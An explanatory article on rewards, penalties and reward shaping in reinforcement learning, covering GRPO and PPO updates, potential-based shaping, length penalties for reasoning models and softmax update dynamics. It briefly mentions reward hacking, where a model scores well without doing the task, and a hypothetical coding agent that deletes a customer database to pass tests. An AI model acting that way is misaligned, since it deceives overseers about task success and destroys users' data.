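# Asymmetric penalties and reward shaping in the training of AI systems

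## Rewards, penalties and reference points

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program acts and receives a number, called a reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty is a negative reward, or an amount subtracted from the reward. Reward shaping adds rewards or penalties to the task's own reward to guide learning. For example, a designer whose robot earns a point for crossing a room might subtract a little for every bump on the way. Researchers developed these methods on games, robots and small simulated worlds. Companies now also apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the models have learned to predict text.

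A developer who wants fewer wrong answers can reward right answers, penalise wrong ones, or do both in unequal amounts. Whether this choice affects what the system learns depends on what the penalty is measured against and how the training algorithm uses it.

### One training step

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes the training of a reasoning model in enough detail for a reader to follow a single step. The step begins with 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic. Each question goes into a short template with instructions to give the reasoning before the answer. The model writes 16 responses to each question, 512 in all. It builds each response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the 16 responses differ.

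Fixed rules then score every response. One program compares the final answer with the known answer, or runs the submitted code against test cases, and a second rule checks that the reasoning is in the required place. The two scores count equally. A program or model that marks responses as correct or incorrect is called a verifier. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge these tasks because it had found that such judges were vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well.

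Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses to a question are correct and that, ignoring the format score, a correct response scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. The average is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each correct response +0.75 and each incorrect response −0.25. DeepSeek's method also divides by the standard deviation of the 16 scores, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. Finally, the algorithm changes the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the four correct responses and lower that of the other twelve. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

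### The update in one formula

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) treats the language model as the policy, the next token as the action, and the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the episode. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines it with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. When only the finished response receives a score and there is no discount, the return equals the reward.

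The baseline is the number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before it updates the policy: 0.25 in the example. The advantage is what remains, and its sign decides whether a sampled response becomes more or less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the update:

$$\hat{g}=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

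Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of that action fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in this direction and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, in proportion to its size. The average is over the sampled batch, and the learning rate scales the step. A baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the estimate much less noisy, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

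Two algorithms built on this formula recur in research on language models. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced at OpenAI. Developers like to use one batch of samples for several updates, but after the first update the samples come from an outdated policy. (Learning is on-policy when the responses come from the current model and off-policy when they come from an older or different one.) PPO is designed for this reuse. It tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that an untrained random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this limit, called clipping, scored 0.82, while the same method without any limit scored −0.39.

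PPO normally takes its baseline from a value function, a second network trained to predict the return from each state. For a language model, this network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The worked example above uses GRPO. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) accurately describes GRPO as PPO with a different advantage function, since GRPO keeps PPO's clipping.

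PPO's clipping range does not have to limit increases and decreases in probability equally. DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10 for one stage of training, which puts the limits on the ratio of new to old probabilities at −9 and 11. This ratio cannot be negative, so only increases could reach a limit.

Average reward captures little of how training has changed a policy, so researchers add two further measures. One is entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. For one state $s$, it is $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. A policy that gives four possible tokens a probability of 0.25 each has an entropy of 1.39. If it instead gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, entropy falls to 0.17, and nearly all samples will be the same token.

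The other measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose two models are each right on half of all attempts. The first always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while the second solves every problem on half of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of 50% and the second has a pass@10 of 99.9%. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use pass@1 to measure accuracy and pass@100 to measure diversity in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study from Meta and the French institute Inria. They found no correlation between a policy's entropy and its pass@100, so neither measure can replace the other.

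### A penalty needs a zero point

An incorrect response in the worked example scored 0, and the update still made it less likely, but the number alone doesn't determine whether the 0 was a penalty. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, point out that subtracting 1 turns every reward between 0 and 1 into a punishment between −1 and 0. An agent with perfect knowledge of its environment would behave exactly as before, because every option loses the same amount. The exception is an agent that can quit, because quitting is worth 0 both before and after the subtraction. A player should keep using a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should walk away if it always pays between −1 and 0.

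*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) shifts rewards in the opposite direction, adding a constant large enough to make them all positive. It also warns against confusing a negative reward, which is only a number below zero, with "negative reinforcement", which in behaviourist psychology means encouraging an action that removes something unpleasant.

A penalty is always relative to a reference point, which in the training of AI systems is a number, a policy or a state of the world.

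The simplest reference point is a fixed number, such as a pass mark. A pupil with 12 marks out of 20 passes if the pass mark is 10 and fails if it is 15. A teacher who grades on a curve compares the pupil with the class average instead. GRPO similarly compares each response's reward with the average reward of the responses sampled for the same prompt.

A reference policy is a standard way of behaving, and a model can be penalized for departing from it whether or not the departure improves the result. For a language model, the reference policy is usually the model as it was before the current stage of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the current policy and the reference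 policy. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures are penalized. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the company also replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. After each replacement, the model was no longer penalized for the departures it had already made.

A reference state is a condition of the world, such as the state an agent started from, that designers compare with the state the agent leaves behind. They can then penalise the agent for the difference, much as a landlord compares a flat with the inventory from the first day of the lease and deducts the cost of whatever is broken. The literature on side effects also calls the reference state a baseline, but below, "baseline" means only the number subtracted from a reward.

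These comparisons can give different results for the same action. A coding agent might get a program to pass its tests by deleting a customer database that caused the error. Its score is then above its group's average. If the model would often have done the same before this stage of training, the penalty for departing from the reference policy is also small. The loss shows up only in a comparison with the earlier state of the world.

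### Optimal behaviour and learned behaviour

The slot machine example is about what a fully informed agent should do. A training run is finite, starts from a particular model and learns from samples, so it may never reach the best policy. People discussing penalties often confuse which policy is best with what training will produce, but two feedback schemes with the same optimal policy may not train equally well.

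Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn very slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model. Reward models are networks that developers train on human preference judgments to score responses, and one is perfectly accurate if it ranks every pair of responses correctly. But if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce, the reward varies little and the gradient almost vanishes. The lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises the bound tenfold. A less accurate reward model can therefore work better if it separates the likely responses more widely. Rescaling the scores does not remove the problem, because they can vary widely across responses that the policy hardly ever produces and still differ little across the likely ones.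 The proofs assume exact gradients, which real training runs lack, but experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with them. In some of these experiments, training on a substitute reward worked better than training on the true one.

Training results can also stay close to what theory predicts. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) trained agents to protect a computer network under several scoring schemes. The schemes that performed poorly all contained penalties and no positive rewards, but the negative scores themselves were probably not the cause. As a check, the study took a successful scheme, which gave 1 when no machine was compromised and 0 otherwise, and subtracted 1 from every score. For an idealised algorithm, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The agents trained with scores of 0 and −1 came close to the original result and did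 better than those trained under two of the poor penalty-only schemes, at least in the tests where the agents acted in random order.

### Asymmetric feedback and asymmetric response

Feedback is asymmetric when rewards and penalties differ in size, frequency or weight. Scoring +1 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one is a difference in size. A model that solves one problem in ten has nine failures for each success, which is a difference in frequency. Weight depends on how the algorithm uses the scores afterwards. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) gives a correct response the advantage $((1-p)/p)^{\beta_{\text{pos}}}$ and an incorrect one $-(p/(1-p))^{\beta_{\text{neg}}}$, where $p$ is the share of correct responses in a group. With both exponents at one half and $p$ at one quarter, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, as in the worked example.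 Raising only $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ to 1 shrinks the penalty on that hard question to −0.33, but enlarges it from −1.73 to −3 on an easy question with $p$ at three quarters.

The weight on positive feedback can also be zero. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with verifiers whose rejections are more reliable than their approvals. A program that fails a valid public test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong in ways the test does not cover. This is a reason to learn from the rejections alone.

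Whether a scheme counts as asymmetric depends partly on whether one compares the push on individual responses or the totals for correct and incorrect responses. In the worked example, each correct response received three times the push of an incorrect one, but there were three times as many incorrect responses, so the totals were equal. Decugis and colleagues classify methods by these totals, and by that measure GRPO is balanced.

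An asymmetric response is a property of the learner, whose behaviour changes more in response to feedback on one side than on the other. The two sides may also change behaviour in different ways. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found, on text-based reasoning tasks only, that correct samples sharpened reasoning patterns that already worked and that incorrect samples promoted exploration. Decugis and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their runs the correct responses resembled one another and the failures were scattered, so equal totals of reward and penalty need not have equal effects. An experiment can demonstrate an asymmetric response only if it matches the feedback on the two sides. If a model changes more under a penalty of 3 than under a reward of 1, the unequal numbers may fully explain the difference.

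## When a penalty and a reward are interchangeable

Doubling every reward and every penalty in a task never changes which policy is best. If each reward $r_t$ becomes $kr_t$ with $k>0$, every possible return is also multiplied by $k$, so the same policy still has the highest expected return. Enlarging the penalties without the rewards, however, changes the task. For example, a gamble that wins 3 or loses 2 with equal chances is worth +0.5 on average, but doubling only the loss lowers its average to −0.5.

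Multiplying all rewards by a common factor can still change the training run. In the basic policy update, a factor of ten has the same effect as a learning rate ten times higher. (GRPO cancels the factor when it divides by the standard deviation.) *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) keeps the factor at 1 for this reason and studies only the effect of adding a constant.

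### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose a designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. Over an episode of $T$ steps with discount factor $\gamma$, the return grows by

$$c+\gamma c+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}c=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

or simply by $cT$ if there is no discount. When all episodes last equally long, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking stands. It also stands when no episode ever ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, because the extra term is then $c/(1-\gamma)$ for everyone. But if the agent's behaviour decides when the episode ends, the constant favours some policies over others. With $\gamma=0.99$, an episode of 5 steps gains $4.9c$ and one of 100 steps gains $63.4c$.

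Suppose an agent starts 5 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. If the agent never reaches the goal, the episode ends after 100 steps. Rewards are not discounted.

| Reward per step | Return for walking to the goal | Return for wandering until the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | −100 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| +1 | 15 | 100 |

With a reward of −1 per step, the agent should walk straight to the goal. With +1 per step, the best plan is to wander for 99 steps and enter the goal on the last one, for a return of 110. Any positive bonus makes this delay worthwhile. Once the bonus exceeds about 0.11 per step, even an agent that never reaches the goal earns more than one that goes there directly.

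A penalty on each step removes the incentive to loiter, but it can create an incentive to end the episode early. Suppose a goal with a reward of 10 is 20 steps away, and a pit that also ends the episode is 1 step away. With a penalty of 1 per step, reaching the goal is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and falling into the pit is worth −1, so the best policy is to jump into the pit. The pit has no reward of its own and is attractive only because the penalties stop there. Without a step penalty, the goal would be worth 10 and the pit 0. The pit becomes the better option when the penalty exceeds about 0.53 per step. To keep the penalty at 1 and still make the goal the better option, a designer has to add a penalty of more than 9 for falling into the pit.

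The result would be different if the agent survived the fall and couldn't climb out. It would then receive −1 a step until the time limit, for a total of −100, and the goal would again be the better choice. If there is no time limit, discounting can make a permanent trap worth risking. With $\gamma=0.9$, a penalty of 1 a step for ever adds up to only 10. A safe route of 30 steps has a total penalty of 9.6, while a shortcut of 2 steps with an even chance of a permanent trap has an expected penalty of 5.95, so the agent should take the shortcut. Without discounting, the expected penalty of the shortcut is infinite. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study the combination of two choices, whether to discount and whether to reward the goal or penalise each action, for robots that can fall down a staircase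 or a steep slope.

Both reversals depend on a reward of zero that designers seldom write down and that the added constant doesn't change. In an episodic task, it is the reward after the episode ends. For Alexander and Hutter's slot machine player, who can always walk away, it is the reward for doing so. To make the shift harmless, the designer has to apply it after the episode ends too. In the pit example, this means also subtracting 1 for every unused step. The goal then totals −90 and the pit −100, which restores the original difference of 10. For discounted tasks without a time limit, adding $c/(1-\gamma)$ once, on arrival in the final state, has the same effect.

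### The same bias in imitation learning

Designers can introduce this bias without choosing a step reward. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations and receives no reward from the task. One family of methods trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with $D$, so the agent gets more reward when its actions are harder to tell apart from the expert's.

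*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compares common ways of turning $D$ into a reward, including $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. Both rise with $D$, so both give the higher reward to whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's. However, the first rewards the agent for every step it stays in the episode, while the second penalizes it for every step.

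Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent reaches the second state, steps back to the first, and then follows the expert's path to the goal. The step back earns about 0, since the expert never takes it. By their calculation, a well-trained discriminator gives about 0.3 for the first step and 0.477 for the step into the goal. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's path returns 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so an agent that maximises this reward will not imitate the expert. The expert's path would return more than the detour only if the reward for the first step were below 0.01.

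The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so the agent got the same positive reward whatever it did. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions. The Hopper task is largely to stay upright, so rewarding the agent for lasting longer already helps. On simulated robot-arm tasks that required speed, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

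A third formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can take either sign, but the problem remains. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating the state after the episode ends like any other state and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert finishes quickly, the agent gets a good reward for having finished. With this change, the agent learned the robot-arm tasks from the human demonstrations.

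### Paying for progress

Most shaping rewards depend on what the agent does, and the obvious choice is to reward it for getting closer to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a given place. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it could collect the reward on every lap without a penalty for the half spent moving away from the goal.

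Klassen's (2016) University of Toronto lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a few states in a row. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right now gives 2 and a move left still gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Without a discount or a time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than any reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move to the left fixes this by returning the round trip to its original total of −2. People who praise an agent for each good step can create the same kind of loop.

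Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the shaping reward is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

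The theorem is that adding $F$ to the task's reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential that is zero wherever an episode can end.

To prove it, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If $s_T$ is a final state, then $\Phi(s_T)=0$ and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the episode never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, so again only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions don't affect $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the expected return of every policy from that state shifts by the same amount. This holds for every starting state, so a policy is optimal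 with the shaping exactly when it is optimal without it. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 10 and falling into a pit gives 0, both end the episode, and there is no discount or step penalty. The designer gives the start and the goal a potential of 0 but leaves the pit at 12, perhaps because a formula based on distance put it there. Falling into the pit now gives a total reward of 12, more than the 10 for reaching the goal. With discounting, a nonzero final potential can cause trouble even if there is only one kind of ending, because the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on when the episode ends. This favours finishing early if the term is positive and delaying if it is negative. The condition also applies to running out of time if a time limit is part of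 the task.

The theorem gives another explanation of why a constant step reward causes trouble. A constant $c$ is the shaping reward for a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. In a task that never ends, this potential is valid, so the constant is harmless. In a task that can end, the potential must be zero in the final state, so the reward for the last move would have to be $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$. An ordinary step bonus or penalty leaves out this final adjustment, which causes both the survival bias and the pit.

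The discount factor inside $F$ also matters. If a designer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ in a discounted task, the penalty for retreating is as large as the reward for advancing, but it comes a step later and so counts for slightly less. With potentials of 0 and 3 and $\gamma=0.99$, going up and straight back down earns 0.03 in shaping rewards after discounting. The gain is small, but an agent with no better source of reward could repeat the loop to collect it again and again.

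Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from adding potentials or multiplying all rewards by a common positive factor, any change to the rewards may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. Designers can often make such assumptions. If episodes have a fixed length, for example, a constant bonus doesn't change the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. One is a larger penalty on an action that was never worth taking. A designer who knows the task well can therefore make some penalties very asymmetric without changing which policy is best.

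### The same best policy, a different search

Two reward schemes with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns it. The clearest cases come from Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

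A designer can make an agent look for the shortest path to a goal by giving it a reward of 1 at the goal and discounting future rewards, or by giving it a penalty of 1 for every move. In a maze without traps or chance events, the best path is the same under both schemes, but the agent may explore differently while learning. If all its estimates of action values start at 0, then under the goal reward every action it tries keeps an estimate of 0 until it first reaches the goal, so the estimates don't record where it has been. Under the move penalty, an action's estimate drops to −1 after the first try (if the agent fully replaces each old estimate with the new one), so the next time the agent is in the same position, it will prefer an action it hasn't tried.

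The choice between a penalty and a reward can determine whether an agent finishes its task at all. In a row of 20 rooms, each with one door to the next room and another back to the first, an agent that picks doors at random needs about 2.1 million moves on average to get through. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that a penalty for each action, or a different choice of starting estimates, is enough to make problems of this kind tractable. This contradicted earlier research, which had concluded that uninformed reinforcement learning takes at least exponential time on them unless designers augment the algorithm.

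Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. Under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, the two learners behave identically. The potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is. According to Klassen's lecture, the ideal potential is the true optimal value of each state, which would leave the agent almost nothing to learn. Designers don't have that value, but they can approximate it. In a grid where each move carries a penalty of 1 and succeeds four times in five, a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This puts a square 8 moves away at −10 and the goal itself at 0, as the theorem requires.

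Sun and colleagues extended the idea to agents that store their value estimates in a neural network. Adding $b$ to every reward moves all the optimal values by $b/(1-\gamma)$, but a new network's outputs still start near zero. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a shift of −0.5, the true values fall by 50, so the untrained network's estimates are far too high. Trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent moves on to actions it has not tried. A positive shift has the opposite effect, because the estimates for tried actions rise above those for untried ones and the agent keeps choosing the actions it has already tried.

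Experiments by Sun and colleagues mostly support this. On five exploration tasks, a shift of −0.5 helped a standard value-based agent. More surprisingly, agents given the usual curiosity bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar situations, did worse than agents with no bonus. That bonus is always positive, so it works like a positive shift and hinders exploration early in training. When the researchers subtracted a constant to make the bonus always negative, the agent did better than with no bonus. When the agent learned from a fixed log of past behaviour, positive shifts helped and negative shifts did harm, because an agent that cannot test an overoptimistic estimate by trying the action benefits from caution.

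Some of the gain on the exploration tasks may have another cause. The formula $b/(1-\gamma)$ assumes that episodes never end. In a navigation task, reaching the goal usually ends the episode, so a negative shift also makes the goal more valuable relative to wandering. Both effects would raise success rates, so comparing success rates does not separate them. Sun and colleagues say that they have no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

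None of this carries over directly to a language model trained with GRPO. A constant added to the scores of all 16 responses drops out when the algorithm subtracts the baseline, but a constant added for each token does not, because responses differ in length.

### Length penalties for language models

A reasoning model controls the length of its answers, and long answers are slow and expensive, so developers penalise length. The crudest method, a fixed penalty per token, can make a short wrong answer score higher than a long correct one. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and takes 4,000 tokens, while a wild guess scores 0 and takes 10. With a penalty of 0.0003 per token, the correct answer's total is −0.2 and the guess's is −0.003. Guessing is the better policy on that question whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.00025 per token.

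One solution is to penalise length only when the answer is right. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out a reward of this kind, which Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025:

$$R=\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{length}-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, a correct response of average length scores 0.75, one a standard deviation longer scores 0.63, and one a standard deviation shorter scores 0.87. If $\alpha$ is at most 1, every correct response scores above 0 and every wrong one scores exactly 0, so a short wrong response never outscores a long correct one. Each correct response is compared only with others to the same prompt, so responses to hard prompts can be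 longer without a heavier penalty.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also applies its graded length penalty only to correct answers, but it gives a score of −1 to any response that exceeds the maximum length. A wrong answer within the limit scores 0, so when the model can't solve a question within the limit, its best policy is to give any answer in time, even a wrong one.

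The simplest length penalty is truncation, which gives a score of 0 to any response over a fixed limit. A wrong answer also scores 0, so the model gains nothing by guessing quickly. But earlier attempts at truncation had often reduced accuracy. In *DLER*, a study from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) traced this loss to the training algorithm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with 16 responses per question and a limit of 4,000 tokens. At the start, all 16 responses scored 0 on nearly half of the questions, mostly because they were too long. The model learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores. Later in training, all 16 responses were correct on close to 40% of the questions, and response length settled at about 2,000 tokens.

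Under plain GRPO, responses got shorter and accuracy on a mathematics competition kept falling. Liu and colleagues made three changes but kept the same length penalty. They normalised the advantages over the whole batch instead of over each question's group, which by itself recovered about 3% in accuracy at roughly the same length. They replaced questions on which all responses had scored the same. They also raised the upper clipping limit, because it often clipped words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to change course. With all three changes, responses became over 70% shorter and accuracy returned to its original level. More elaborate length penalties, tried with the same recipe, shifted the balance between length and accuracy but did not improve the trade-off.

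With a small training set, the recipe made responses 55% shorter but lowered accuracy on some tasks. Liu and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by merging the trained model with the original, though responses were then only 47% shorter.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite view and blames the penalty, because a single penalty for the whole response falls on necessary and redundant steps alike. Its method, SWAP, estimates how much each step raises the model's own probability of the correct answer, and puts most of the penalty for excess length on the steps that contribute least. SWAP shortened reasoning by 64.3% on average and raised accuracy by 5.7% relative to the base model. This comparison shows that the method works, but not whether a step-level penalty beats truncation with Liu and colleagues' training recipe.

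## What one reward or one penalty does to a model's probabilities

A language model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so a reward or penalty cannot change only one of them. A penalty on a wrong token must make some other token more likely, and that token may be wrong too.

The network first gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, called a logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities:

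$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by about 2.72.

### The softmax update

Suppose the model has sampled token $a$ and the advantage is $A$. The policy update follows the gradient of $A\log\pi_a$, and $\log\pi_a=z_a-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$. The first term depends only on the sampled token's logit. The derivative of the second sum with respect to any logit $z_v$ is $\pi_v$. With step size $\eta$, the logits therefore change by

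$$\Delta z_a=\eta A(1-\pi_a),\qquad \Delta z_v=-\eta A\,\pi_v\quad\text{for every other token }v$$

A reward raises the logit of the sampled token and lowers the logits of all the others. A penalty does the reverse, and the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the step size is 1 and the advantage is +1 or −1. Penalising the first token changes the logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Multiplying each probability by $e$ raised to its logit change gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing the results by their sum gives the second-to-last row of probabilities below.

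| Update | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| Reward token 1 | 0.741 | 0.184 | 0.075 | 0.73 |
| Penalise token 1 | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 | 0.98 |
| Penalise token 3 | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.69 |

Penalising token 1, the most likely token, spreads probability over the alternatives. Penalising token 3, which is unlikely, concentrates probability on token 1 and reduces entropy even more than rewarding token 1 does. Token 2 becomes less likely even though its logit rises by 0.3, because token 1's logit rises by 0.6. The update doesn't depend on whether token 1 is correct, so if tokens 1 and 3 are both wrong answers, penalising token 3 makes the model more confident in token 1.

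Let $S$ be the sum of the squared probabilities, which is larger when the distribution is more concentrated. After a small penalty step on token $a$, another token gains probability if its own probability exceeds $S-\pi_a$. Here $S$ is 0.46, so penalising token 3 sets the threshold at 0.36, and only token 1, the most likely token, gains. Penalising token 1 puts the threshold below zero, so both other tokens gain.

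A reward lowers the logits of all the other tokens, but it can still make some of them more likely. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, rewarding the third also raises the second, to 0.088, because the first loses so much probability.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, gave the name "squeezing effect" to the way probability concentrates after a penalty. They showed that the penalised token always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains. The other alternatives tend to lose more when the distribution is more concentrated and when the penalised token is rarer, as the threshold rule also implies.

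In an extreme case, almost all of the favourite's gain comes from tokens that were not penalised. If the third token above is split into one with probability 0.099 and one with 0.001, and the 0.001 token is penalised, the favourite rises from 0.6 to 0.680. Less than 0.001 of that 0.080 increase can come from the penalised token. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the squeezing effect in a softmax with no neural network, so the effect does not depend on anything specific to language models.

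### Penalties without a floor

A reward raises the chosen token's logit in proportion to $1-\pi_a$, where $\pi_a$ is the token's probability, so repeated rewards have less and less effect as that probability approaches 1. A penalty lowers the logit in proportion to the same quantity, so its effect on the logit grows towards a maximum as the token becomes rarer.

If a token has a probability of 0.5 and a single alternative, ten rewards with a step size of 1 raise its probability to 0.954. The first reward raises its logit by 0.5 and the tenth by only 0.051. Ten penalties instead lower its probability to about 1 in 86 million, and from the fourth onwards each one lowers its logit by nearly 1.

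When a model learns from its own samples, each penalty on a token makes further penalties on it less likely. After five of these penalties, the token's probability is about 1 in 4,000, so the model will seldom produce it and seldom receive a sixth. With a fixed dataset, the model is penalized for the same rejected response on every pass, however unlikely that response has become. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that many methods create penalties by reversing the sign of the learning rate, and so lose the convergence guarantees of ordinary training.

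*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Huawei, states the problem as a theorem. Suppose a model is trained on the loss $-r\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability of a response and $r$ is its reward. If $r$ is negative, then as $\pi$ approaches 0 the loss falls without limit and its derivative with respect to $\pi$, $-r/\pi$, grows without limit. The paper concludes that the better a model suppresses a bad response, the less stable its training becomes.

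The gradient in the second part of the theorem explodes with respect to the probability, but training changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting parameters that change the logits. For a single token, the derivative of $\pi$ with respect to its own logit is $\pi(1-\pi)$. Multiplying the theorem's gradient by this gives the gradient with respect to the logit, $-r(1-\pi)$, which never exceeds the size of the reward. A bounded gradient can still do damage over thousands of steps if it never fades.

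As a remedy, *RIFT* keeps the logarithm for correct responses but uses the plain probability for incorrect ones. The loss for an incorrect response is then $-r\pi$, which lies between 0 and the size of the penalty. The gradient on a token's logit is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, so at a probability of 0.001 it is a thousandth of what it would be with the logarithm.

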